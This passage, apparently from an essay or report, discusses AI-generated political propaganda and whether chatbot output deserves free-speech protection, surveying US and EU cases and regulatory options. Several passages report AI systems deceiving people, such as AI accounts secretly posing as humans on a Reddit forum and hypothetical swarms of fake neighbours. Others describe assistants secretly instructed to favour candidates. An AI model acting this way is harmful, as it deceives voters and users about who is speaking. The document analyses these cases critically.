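An experiment that gives the true and false sides unequal means is still missing. Researchers could build an artificial social media feed and randomly vary the ratio of true to false messages, from equal numbers to twenty false messages for each true one, and how long the first rebuttal takes to appear. The results would show how outnumbered and how late true messages can be and still counter false ones. The analysis should include people who scroll past the rebuttal.

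Nobody knows whether false beliefs planted by AI last as long as corrections do, because ethical researchers correct the falsehood straight away. They could instead use invented facts about a fictional town, which would harm nobody who believed them for two months.

To test the effect on trust, researchers could randomly vary the share of fabricated testimonies people see, tell them about the fakes, and then show them genuine testimonies on a new subject. If belief in the genuine ones fell sharply as the share of fakes rose, flooding would have some of the same effect as censorship.

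The comparison with officials needs historical evidence. Researchers could collect several hundred statements that governments officially called false, in countries with different parties in power. Ten years later, independent panels could judge the statements again without knowing what the government had decided. The share of government decisions that the panels found correct would be a first estimate of *q*, and it would be most informative for statements that had embarrassed the government.

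## Whether machine-made speech deserves the same protection

When an official suppresses a leaflet, its writer loses something, but it is harder to say who loses when an official suppresses a chatbot's answer. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology said on a September 2026 panel that "Robots don't have First Amendment rights" (Congressional Internet Caucus Academy, 2026). The loser might be the person who put the model to work, the company that built it, or the person reading the answer, though some scholars think nobody loses.

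If a chatbot's output is protected speech, American courts will presume that a law restricting it for its content is invalid. If it isn't, a legislature needs little more than a sensible reason to restrict it, and could regulate the political views in that output much as it regulates a car's brakes.

### The person who deploys it

The simplest argument for protection is that an AI model is a tool. On a panel, Corbin Barthold, who wrote TechFreedom's paper on AI and now works for the technology trade group NetChoice, compared it to a video camera. He added that a state can't get around the freedom of the press by taxing newspapers' ink and paper. On this view, a leaflet that a small group translates into thirty languages with AI is still the group's own speech.

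People often speak in words they didn't choose. A senator who reads out a speechwriter's draft is speaking, and the managers in St Petersburg were surely responsible for posts that their staff wrote. This weakens the objection that some users of AI contribute very little, such as someone who tells a swarm of AI agents to make Ohioans angry about data centres and leaves everything else to the software. Unlike the senator, though, the swarm's operator isn't willing to be publicly associated with the message.

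Many propagandists also have no rights under the US Constitution, because the Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020) that foreign organisations operating abroad have none. Any right to a Russian agency's messages would belong to the Americans who might want to read them.

### The company that built it

AI companies rely mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws applied to. A majority also said that choosing, ranking and labelling other people's posts is a form of expression, as editing a newspaper is. The Florida case is still going. Masnick reports that in June 2026 the judge again treated moderation as protected but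 decided the case needed a trial.

Barthold argues that an AI company makes the same sort of choices when it selects training data, decides what to reward in later training, and sets limits on the model's output. In early 2024, Google's image generator drew Asian Vikings and Black Nazis. People blamed Google, which then changed the system. Barthold thinks nobody would have cared if the pictures hadn't reflected the company's choices.

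But those choices shape how a model generally responds, and the company rarely chooses a particular answer. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised this difficulty in a separate opinion in *Moody*. If a platform's staff decide to remove posts that support some position and write software to find them, the software carries out their decision. But Barrett asked, without answering, whether any human being makes "an inherently expressive choice" when the staff leave a language model to work out which posts are hateful.

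Barthold replies that Jackson Pollock didn't know where each drop of paint would land. And in 1995 the Supreme Court protected the organisers of a Boston parade who let almost anyone march. Barthold therefore thinks a computer's output should be protected if a human made some choice, however far back, and the result is expressive. But a human made some choice behind almost anything a computer produces, so this test depends almost entirely on what counts as expressive.

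Barrett's distinction would have the awkward result of giving most protection to the slanted assistant, which has the best chance of swinging an election. A company that orders its assistant to favour one candidate has plainly chosen a message, so it has a strong claim to protection. The claim is weaker for a company that lets its assistant answer each voter as helpfully as it can, because that company has chosen less of what the assistant says.

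Companies also have a reason not to claim a chatbot's words as their own. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, points out that a company that relies only on its users' right to receive content can still deny being the publisher when somebody sues for defamation. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), a court ordered Google in July to defend such a case about false statements by its AI. A company that wants an editor's freedom over what its assistant tells voters should arguably also have an editor's liability.

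### The listener, and a magazine from Peking

In 1963 the US Post Office held back a copy of *Peking Review*, a Chinese magazine, addressed to the pamphlet publisher Corliss Lamont. A law passed the year before required it to detain unsealed foreign mail that officials judged to be "communist political propaganda". Staff sorted the mail at ten or eleven screening points and sent each addressee a card for requesting delivery. If the card didn't come back within 20 days, they destroyed the item and assumed the person wanted nothing similar in future. Until March 1965 the Post Office also kept a list of people who had asked for such mail. Lamont sued instead of returning the card, and the Post Office took the lawsuit as proof he wanted the magazine.

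The U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Justice William Douglas rested the decision on the narrow ground that people had to ask the government in writing for their own mail. He thought this would deter many of them, especially teachers and others who could lose their jobs if officials doubted their loyalty. Justice William Brennan went further in a separate opinion. He said the case might have been troublesome if it had depended on the senders' rights, but the addressees had their own right to receive the propaganda. Without that right, he wrote, there would be "a barren marketplace of ideas that had only sellers and no buyers".

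*Lamont v. Postmaster General* was the first case in which a justice used the phrase "marketplace of ideas" in an opinion, according to the Free Speech Center's article on the case. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Listeners' Rights in the Time of Propaganda* calls *Lamont* the first case to establish that listeners have rights that don't derive from a speaker's.

This is probably the best American precedent for protecting AI output, because it doesn't require identifying a speaker. Toni Massaro and Helen Norton made the argument in "Siri-ously?" (2016), when the best-known talking software was Apple's Siri. *AI & Freedom of Speech* (2026) summarises their case as resting on the value of speech to listeners and the danger of government suppression, and says the question needs another look now that AI writing can pass for human writing. In "Freedom of Speech and AI Output" (2023), Eugene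 Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson also rely mainly on the rights of users, who listen to a chatbot and use its output in their own speech. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, gives the examples of a patient asking about a diagnosis and a tenant asking about her legal rights. Barthold observes that Americans have a right to read Aristotle even though he, too, has no First Amendment rights.

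However, Lamont knew where his magazine came from, and he wanted it. Brennan noted that people who didn't want such mail could already tell the Post Office to stop delivering it. A voter who hears from a fake neighbour hasn't asked for Russian propaganda and doesn't know she is getting it. *Lamont* gives her a right to read what the Russian agency writes, but it would be a stretch to say it also gives the agency a right to approach her under a false identity.

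A later case, *Meese v. Keene* (1987), supports that reading. A California politician wanted to show three Canadian films that the Justice Department had classed as "political propaganda" under a law that made foreign governments' agents disclose their role. The Supreme Court upheld the law, reasoning that disclosure left people free to watch the films and gave viewers more information for judging them.

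### The argument that nobody is speaking

Other scholars think no speaker can be found behind machine-made speech, and that the law should accept this. In "The First Amendment Does Not Protect Replicants" (2021), Lawrence Lessig uses "replicants" to mean systems that work out what to say in ways their makers neither intended nor could predict. He thinks legislatures should be free to decide how far to protect what replicants say, since no person said it.

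Peter Salib, in "AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech" (2024), discusses safety laws, such as a rule that models must not explain how to make a chemical weapon. He argues that a chatbot's answer doesn't express the company's message, because companies build chatbots to say almost anything, and that it isn't the user's speech either, because the user only asked the question. Salib accepts that restricting output can burden people who want to read or use it, but he thinks courts should in those cases apply a less strict test than they apply to restrictions on speech itself.

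The TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, draws a parallel with copyright, which doesn't cover work that no human created. Lawyers have also cited a case about Blackie, a talking cat who performed in Augusta, Georgia, and whose owners objected to buying a business licence. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* recounts that the judges joked that even if Blackie had a right to free speech, his owners needn't assert it for him, since he could "clearly speak for himself".

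In *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, Bambauer repeats Volokh's reply to this view, which is to ask whether Florida could ban ChatGPT from producing anything critical of the state's governor, Ron DeSantis. Almost everyone would say no, including people who are sure ChatGPT isn't a speaker. The reason is the one Schauer gave for protecting speech in general, that governments have an interest in silencing their critics. It applies no matter who or what wrote the criticism. Salib's milder test would probably stop such a ban too. The two sides may therefore disagree less about this kind of censorship than about weapons recipes and fake accounts.

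### What judges have said since 2025

A Florida court was the first to face the question. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its chatbot characters, died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed and wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". In her view, the company hadn't shown why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) count as speech. In a passage that Courthouse News quotes, she said the company had to explain how chatbots resemble media the courts already protect, not just show that they do.

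Conway let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, as the Free Speech Center reported. But Tech Policy Press' *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) reads the order as giving users that right only where a speaker intends to say something. If so, the listener argument would do little to protect chatbot output, because courts would again have to look for a speaker, which *Lamont* seemed to make unnecessary.

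Goldman found Conway's order baffling, since stringing words together is more or less what speech is. Conway had relied on Barrett's doubts about software that simply gives people what they will like. Bambauer answers that Disney makes superhero films to give audiences what they want, and the films are still speech.

The two critics disagree about another part of the order, in which Conway let some claims go ahead because they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, and not the ideas in its conversations. Bambauer thinks that was right, while Goldman thinks nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it says. This disagreement may matter more for propaganda than whether output is speech. A rule against AI posing as a human neighbour also concerns how a message is delivered, not its ideas, but Goldman's objection would apply if judges had to examine what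 the "neighbour" said to enforce the rule.

The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the order. Three later disputes come close to the question:

- In August 2026 a federal judge in San Jose refused to block a California law on personalised feeds for children. Meta, YouTube and TikTok hadn't shown that their feeds were expressive, he found, because a decision to rely on an algorithm's "number-crunching capabilities" isn't an expressive judgement. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) objects that he built on a question Barrett never answered. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, reports that he called the feeds a "mirror" of users' own interests.
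- In September Elon Musk's company xAI failed to block a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of real people. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026) reports that xAI called the law a restriction on free speech and Minnesota called it narrowly tailored. But the judge ruled against the company mainly because it had waited nearly three months to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed.
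- OpenAI has raised the First Amendment against a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University. She disputes that defence in a filing that Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes.

Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* found in July that courts had given no definitive guidance, and no appeals court seems to have given any since. None of these cases is about politics. If judges settle the status of AI output in a case about a death or a fake nude, they may adopt a rule that suits those facts and then have to apply it to a chatbot that criticises a governor.

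### A chatbot, a neighbour and a thousand neighbours

One can use Scanlon's argument from the listener's autonomy to judge persuasion without first deciding whether machines speak. An example is an attempt to persuade a voter who is unsure whether her town should borrow money for a new school.

In the first case, a chatbot labelled as the campaign's own gives her accurate reasons to vote yes. Scanlon's argument protects this speech, because an official who stopped it would be deciding for her which reasons she may weigh. A chatbot can make more claims than she has time to check, which makes judging harder, but she can still judge for herself. She can't check everything in a book either, and she can stop reading or put the claims to another chatbot.

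In the next case, the same chatbot gives the same reasons but claims to be Dave from Elm Street, with two children at the old school. The reasons are just as good, but she may also be trusting the honesty and local knowledge of a man who doesn't exist. Read literally, Scanlon's 1972 principle still protects the message, because her belief that Dave exists is another false belief of the kind the principle covers.

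That looks like a fault in the principle, and Scanlon came to a similar view. In "Freedom of Expression and Categories of Expression" (1979), he weighed the interests of speakers, audiences and bystanders instead. Audiences have an interest in good conditions for making up their minds, and Dave makes those conditions worse.

An unsigned leaflet is different because it withholds a name without supplying a false one, and readers can discount it accordingly. Dave is closer to the accounts that University of Zurich researchers secretly ran on Change My View, a Reddit debating forum. The moderators revealed the experiment in 2025. The AI had posed as a trauma counsellor, among others. Many of the forum's members were angry, even though they had come to have their views challenged.

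Finally, a thousand accounts like Dave's say they are voting yes. They needn't give reasons, because the voter treats their number as evidence of what her town thinks, and the operator has forged that evidence. Respect for her judgement gives almost no ground for protecting the forgery. If each account were labelled as run by the campaign, she would learn nothing about the town from them, and she could mute them all.

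The thousand labelled accounts might still bury what her real neighbours wrote. There is some reason to object to that on grounds of autonomy, since she would have less to weigh, but she hasn't been deceived. Autonomy is therefore a clearer objection to disguise than to volume. The neighbours who wrote something and found no readers have a stronger complaint about volume, as does Meiklejohn, who wanted voters to hear every relevant view.

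An experiment could measure how much of the persuasion depends on disguise. Researchers would give three groups the same arguments, one from a labelled chatbot, one from a chatbot posing as a man called Dave, and one from Dave with a fake crowd agreeing with him. Suppose the labelled chatbot moves opinion by 10 points, Dave by 11, and Dave with the crowd by 18. Disguise would then account for 1 of the 11 points for Dave alone and 8 of the 18 for Dave with the crowd. A rule requiring honesty about the source would remove those points and leave the 10 that came from the arguments.

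Existing research suggests that Dave's share might be small if he is labeled only as "AI", because such labels have little effect. It might be larger if the label warns readers that somebody is trying to change their minds, because that warning makes chatbots less persuasive. So the voter may care more that Dave is working for the campaign than that he is a machine.

### The same question in Europe

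European judges have less need to decide whether a machine can speak. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom "to receive and impart information and ideas", so it covers listeners as well as speakers. It also lets governments restrict expression by law where that is "necessary in a democratic society" for one of several listed aims, including national security and the rights of others. Most cases therefore depend on whether the government had a good enough reason and went no further than it needed to.

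*Autronic AG v. Switzerland* (1990) is a European counterpart to *Lamont*. A Swiss electronics company wanted to show visitors to a trade fair a Soviet television channel that it received by satellite. The Swiss authorities refused permission unless the Soviet Union consented. The company had little interest in the programmes' content, because it was trying to sell dishes. The European Court of Human Rights still found that the refusal had violated the company's freedom to receive information. The decision gives some support for protecting a chatbot's answers for their readers' sake, though the court doesn't seem to have ruled on a chatbot yet.

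But the European Union gives foreign propaganda weaker protection than America does. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it banned the Russian state broadcaster RT. RT France sued, and in July the EU's General Court upheld the ban as a proportionate and temporary response to propaganda for the war. French viewers had no right to receive RT equivalent to Lamont's right to receive the *Peking Review*.

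The European Court also expects governments to keep the media diverse, which the US Supreme Court in *Moody* treated as outside a government's role. In *NIT v. Moldova* (2022), the European Court accepted Moldova's decision to revoke the licence of a television channel whose news persistently favoured one party.

Under this approach, a court could protect the labelled chatbot, uphold a ban on the thousand false neighbours, and debate Dave's case without deciding whether anybody was speaking. But the court would have to trust officials more than an American court would. That may be risky, since the channel that Moldova closed supported the opposition.

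## What governments could restrict, and whether to trust them with it

How much trust a law requires depends largely on what officials must decide to enforce it. Enforcing a ban on false political claims requires them to decide what is true, while enforcing a limit on automated calls only requires them to count the calls. The table lists the main proposals roughly in that order. Duties on AI companies come last because they range from keeping records to giving answers the government considers accurate.

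| Measure | What an official must judge | Effect on a propagandist's costs | Who else it burdens | How an official could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on deepfakes or false claims | Whether content is false and harmful | Makes distribution riskier | Satirists, people who repost | Prosecute critics, ignore allies |
| Labels on AI output | Whether a machine made it | Adds a little to making content | Honest users of AI | Label genuine footage as fake |
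| Disclosure of bots and sponsors | Who runs or pays for an account | Makes exposure harder to buy in secret, may reduce acceptance | Small groups, nervous donors | Compile lists of opponents |
| Proof of personhood | Whether an account has a person behind it | Makes distribution dearer | Anonymous speakers, people without documents | Refuse or cancel credentials |
| Limits on volume | How much somebody sent | Makes distribution and exposure dearer | Busy but honest campaigns | Set the limit to hurt one movement |
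| Duties on AI companies | Anything from records to truth | Makes content dearer | AI companies and their users | Dictate what a chatbot answers |

### Bans on deepfakes and false claims

Twenty-nine American states had laws on AI deepfakes in elections in August 2026, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). Minnesota and Texas ban these deepfakes for a set period before a vote, and Maryland bans them all year. Most of the other states require a disclosure. Courts have permanently blocked the laws in California and Hawaii.

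In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes videos under the name "Mr Reagan", posted a parody advert in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her a diversity hire. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced it and in September signed two laws. One let anyone who received a "materially deceptive" election video sue over it. The other, described in Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025), would have made platforms remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported near an election. Judge John Mendez struck down both in August 2025.

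The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on the first law in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in dealing with them, but the law failed because of how it did so. It punished deepfakes that might harm a candidate but not those that might help one. It let people sue without having suffered any harm, even over a repost, which in Mendez's view let almost anyone "act as a censorship czar". It also allowed parody only with a disclaimer, and the required text was too large to fit on Kohls's videos, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him. California appealed, and the two sides filed briefs in January and March 2026.

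Mendez suggested narrower laws, such as one against lies about when and where to vote, which is close to the ban Hasen proposes. He also thought the state could have relied on counterspeech. California's expert had said deepfakes spread too fast for that, while the other side's expert pointed to Community Notes, the corrections that users of X write for one another's posts, and to X's chatbot, Grok. Both experts had a point. Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, found that a note cut further reposts by nearly half. But because notes arrive late, they cut reposts over a post's whole life by only about 12 per cent.

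Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes is still in force, though no court has decided whether it violates the First Amendment. The law makes it a crime to share a deepfake within 90 days of an election if the person knows it is fake and means to hurt a candidate or influence the result, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, asked for an injunction. In February 2026 a federal appeals court rejected Franson's request because she had waited 16 months to make it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The court also agreed that Kohls couldn't sue, since the law didn't cover videos he had labelled as parody.

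Elon Musk's company X Corp. sued separately. A judge rejected its claim that Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts, overrides the Minnesota law. Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) reports that the court had put X's constitutional claims on hold until the appeal in Kohls's case ended. Kohls's case is now on hold for possible coordination with X's.

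Minnesota's evidence that counterspeech can't cope was also weaker than it looked. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024) recounts that Stanford professor Jeff Hancock, one of the state's two experts, cited an article that didn't exist. Hancock had used ChatGPT to help prepare his statement, which the judge threw out.

Hawaii's law, which applied to adverts, covered anyone who recklessly distributed deceptive media with disregard for the risk of "changing the voting behavior of voters", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). Every campaign advert is meant to change how people vote, so the law's reach depended almost entirely on what officials considered deceptive. A judge struck it down in January 2026 after the satirical website The Babylon Bee sued.

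Even a ban that survives in court may miss the people it is aimed at. Since 2019, Texas has banned deepfake videos in the last 30 days of a campaign. The false video about James Talarico appeared two weeks before the 2026 election, and its makers were apparently in Russia. Texan prosecutors could reach only the Texans who reposted it, many of whom probably believed it.

Singapore offers some evidence on how officials use a broader power. Since October 2019, its ministers have been able to order corrections to statements they consider false, and anyone who receives an order can challenge it in court only afterwards. The first four orders all concerned opposition politicians, an opposition party or a website critical of the government. But an order usually leaves the original post up with the government's reply attached, so readers can still judge for themselves.

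### Labels on what machines make

Officials enforcing a labelling rule have to judge only how content was made. But labels don't seem to make arguments less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on average. About 95 per cent of those who saw a label believed it, yet the labels had no significant effect on people's opinions, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they meant to share it.

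Readers may have been right to ignore the label, since the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it. (The label also described the AI as an expert, so a plainer one might have had slightly more effect.) But a photograph counts as evidence only if a camera took it, so a label on a fake picture of a flooded polling station gives voters information they need. Machine-readable marks could also let people filter out AI content and researchers count it.

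But labels can make the fakes they miss more believable. Suppose a feed contains 80 real pictures and 20 fakes, and 15 of the fakes carry labels. Of the 85 unlabelled pictures, 80 are real, so a reader can reasonably raise her trust in an unlabelled picture from 80 to 94 per cent. She then has more reason to believe the five remaining fakes, which probably come from the people most determined to deceive her.

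The European Union now has the broadest labelling law of any group of democracies. Article 50 of its AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. AI systems must make clear to people that they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. Anyone who publishes a deepfake, or AI-generated text on matters of public interest, must disclose that AI was used. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes an exception for text that a person has substantively reviewed and for which somebody takes editorial responsibility.

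AI companies must also put machine-readable marks on what their systems generate. An amending law, the Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply but didn't change the other Article 50 duties, as Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* explains. Breaches can cost €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq (2026). The European Commission's guidelines on these rules aren't binding. CMS's *EU AI Act transparency real world examples* (2026) dates them to 20 July.

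The exception for reviewed text could matter more than the label. The French agency that published 8,913 AI-written articles would have had to label them or have somebody review them. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 740 hours, so the agency would lose some of the savings from using AI. It would also need an editor willing to take responsibility for the articles. But a propagandist may ignore the law, and it is too early to say how often anyone will enforce it.

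China's rules, in force since September 2025, go further in some ways. AI services must add visible labels to content that could confuse people and hidden labels to the file's data. Users must declare AI content when they post it, and platforms must look for undeclared content and mark it as suspected AI. A service may provide content without a visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the service must then keep a record of who received it for at least six months. Chinese platforms must also know their users' real identities, so these records could help the police identify someone who posted a joke the government disliked. The rules cover only AI content, so pro-government comments that Chinese officials write themselves need no label.

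### Who is speaking, and who pays

To enforce a rule on bots or sponsors, an official has to find out who is behind a message, whatever the message says. Since 2019, California has banned some undisclosed bots that try to sell something or influence a vote. The law applies only if the operator intends to mislead people about the bot being artificial. The chatbot posing as Dave from Elm Street would meet that condition, but someone would first have to find its operator. There seems to be no published court decision against a political bot under the law.

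Software that detects fake accounts will also flag real people. Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, of which 1 per cent are fake. If its software catches 95 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the genuine accounts, it will flag 950,000 fakes and 990,000 real people. The platform could ask flagged users for more proof that they are real before suspending them, but a dissident might leave the platform rather than provide it.

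Disclosure of sponsors looks more useful, as a recent case involving the United States military illustrates. In *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, DiResta (2026) describes seven news websites that appear to belong to a Pentagon propaganda network. Older sites in the network named US Central Command as their sponsor, though inconspicuously. At least two of the newer ones mention only an unnamed media organisation with US government funding, and their social media profiles disclose nothing.

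One of them, Entorno Diario, wrote about Latin America. About 70 per cent of the articles that DiResta recovered mentioned China, apparently none of them favourably. Most of what the site published was true. She checked 42 articles and found one major factual error, a confusion between two criminal gangs. The slant came from what the site covered and the connections it implied. One article linked a murder in Bogotá to a Chinese company's delay in building a hospital, because an ambulance had to take the victim to a hospital farther away.

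The site's Spanish account on X got over 56 million views from 227 posts, or about 247,000 per post. Its English account, with similar material, got 2,426 views from 135 posts, or 18 per post. DiResta infers that somebody paid to promote the Spanish posts, though X has no complete public archive of adverts to prove it. She found that a military contractor, General Dynamics Information Technology, was buying Google adverts for all seven sites, but that doesn't establish who gave the orders.

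Twenty-four readers asked Grok to check Entorno Diario's claims, and one user asked who was paying for the post. In the replies DiResta reviewed, Grok assessed the claims but never identified the American government as the source. A law against falsehood would have done nothing about these sites, but if every promoted post had to name its sponsor, readers would have known who was paying. Such a rule would need enforcing, since Meta flagged several of the network's adverts for lacking a required disclaimer.

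Disclosure rules can also hurt honest campaigns considerably. The EU's rules on political advertising, which took full effect in October 2025, require each advert to disclose who paid, how much, and how it was targeted. Google and Meta responded by ending political adverts in the EU, blaming the complexity of the rules. This took cheap adverts away from new parties that had relied on them, without affecting hidden operations that used fake accounts.

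Sponsors sometimes have good reasons to stay anonymous. In the 1950s Alabama demanded the membership list of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. The US Supreme Court blocked the demand in 1958 because members faced violence and losing their jobs. A disclosure rule is safer if it covers large advertising budgets and foreign governments but exempts people who give $20.

### Proving that an account is a person

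A platform could require its users to prove that they are human. The simplest way is to demand an identity card, which would end anonymous speech on that platform. Anonymity has long protected unpopular speakers. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court sided with Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax.

In 2007, South Korea began requiring large websites to verify the identity of anyone who posted. Abusive comments fell by less than one percentage point, according to the country's own regulator, and in 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users from one company. The Constitutional Court struck down the law in 2012.

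Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, describe a way to prove that somebody is a person without revealing which person. It works roughly like this:

1. Someone visits an issuer, such as a government office, and shows that they are a real person who doesn't already have a credential.
2. Their phone creates a secret number and keeps it. The issuer adds a matching public code to a list of valid holders.
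3. When they open an account on a website, the phone proves that its secret matches some code on the list, without revealing which one. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof.
4. The phone also combines the secret with the website's name to make a pseudonym. The pseudonym is always the same on that website, so the person can't open a thousand accounts there, but it is different everywhere else, so websites can't compare notes.

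If the system works as designed, even the issuer and the website together couldn't tell who wrote a post. A dissident could prove she was a person and stay anonymous. She would still need the issuer to give her a credential, and a government that dislikes her could refuse. Several competing issuers would reduce that danger, but would also let one person collect several credentials.

Personhood credentials would raise the cost of distributing propaganda, which cheap text doesn't reduce. If people rented out their credentials for $20 each, a thousand accounts would cost $20,000, twice what the invented campaign at the start spent on all its accounts and websites. That could ruin the person in Gaibandha but would be a trivial expense for Russia. A credential also shows only that a person holds the account, not that they wrote the posts or believe them. No large platform has published a trial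 showing how much such a system reduces influence operations.

### Limits on volume

Limits on volume require the least judgement about content, and private companies have tested them. In April 2020 WhatsApp let users forward the most heavily forwarded messages to only one chat at a time, and within weeks it reported a 70 per cent fall in such messages. The limit applied regardless of content, so it slowed useful health advice as well as rumours.

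American law already requires callers to get a person's consent before calling their mobile phone with an artificial or recorded voice. Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, calls in a cloned voice of President Biden urged voters not to vote. *Deepfake Crackdowns* describes how the Federal Communications Commission ruled the following month that AI voices count as artificial under the existing law, and later proposed a multi-million-dollar fine. The commission didn't need to decide whether the message was false.

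Such a rule has to treat all content alike. Congress once exempted calls to collect debts owed to the government, and in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down the exemption because it favoured one subject over others. The political consultants who brought the case wanted the Court to strike down the whole restriction on automated calls so that they could make them too, but the Court left the restriction in place.

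Limits on posts are harder to make work. A swarm can publish 50,000 posts a day by spreading them over 1,000 accounts at 50 each, which is no more than some enthusiastic people write. So a limit on posts probably needs proof of personhood as well. A limit on advertising would be more effective, since a campaign's main expense is getting attention. Britain caps parties' spending on national campaigns, but the US Supreme Court ruled against such caps in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976).

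### Duties on AI companies

Minnesota's ban on tools that make fake nude images of real people targets the companies that supply them. It passed by 197 votes to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). A similar EU ban took effect on 2 December. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought Minnesota had a stronger case than California had with election deepfakes, because intimate images are much further from political speech. A law that stopped AI tools from imitating candidates would have the same problem as California's, because it would block Kohls's parody along with the forgeries.

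Disclosure rules may fare better in court. A California law requires AI companies to say what is in their training data. Musk's company xAI is challenging the law, and a judge refused to block it while the case proceeds. xAI has appealed, as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports.

A duty to monitor for propaganda would add little to the cost of content, because a propagandist can switch to an open-weight model.

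Slanted assistants are different because their users can't easily avoid a slant they don't know about. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, proposed a policy on this under an executive order from President Trump, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) warns that a company may be deceiving consumers if it steers a model's output in ways they wouldn't expect, even to comply with a state law such as Colorado's. The company might have a defence if it states honestly what its model is meant to do.

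A company that sells an assistant as neutral and secretly instructs it to favour a candidate has cheated its customers. ICLE accepts that the FTC can act against false advertising but points out that AI companies promise very little. OpenAI, for example, tells users that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent. But a company that warns users about mistakes hasn't told them about a deliberate slant.

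The FTC would have trouble proving one without judging the answers themselves, which was Kazaryan's objection. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) make much the same objection for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*. A narrower rule would require companies to record any instruction or training meant to favour a party or candidate, and to tell users about it. An investigator could then check whether the record was complete without deciding which party deserved the better answer. The rule would miss unintended slants and any that a company took care not to write down.

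### Governments that want the same tools

The officials who would enforce these rules work for governments that also make propaganda. *U.S. Wants AI Propaganda to “Suppress Dissenting Arguments”* (Biddle, 2025) describes a document listing technology that US Special Operations Command hoped to buy within five to seven years. The list included AI agents to "increase the scale of influence operations" abroad. The command wanted to suppress dissenting arguments and "control narratives and influence audiences in real time".

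This was a wish list, so it doesn't show that the command has bought or used such a system. A spokesman told Biddle that humans would oversee any AI and that the command doesn't target Americans. Law and Pentagon policy generally forbid it from doing so. But posts cross borders easily, so an American who reads Spanish could have seen Entorno Diario's.

A government's use of propaganda abroad gives its officials an interest in how a disclosure law treats their own work, though it doesn't prove that the government would abuse the law at home. If a rule against hidden sponsors exempted the military, readers would be unable to trust a source that disclosed no sponsor, and other governments would have an excuse to exempt their own militaries.

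### The fight over the Global Engagement Center

The State Department's Global Engagement Center, set up in 2016, tracked foreign propaganda. Republicans accused it of helping to censor Americans. Its authority lapsed in December 2024, and in April 2025 the Trump administration closed the office that had replaced it. The Justice Department had already disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence.

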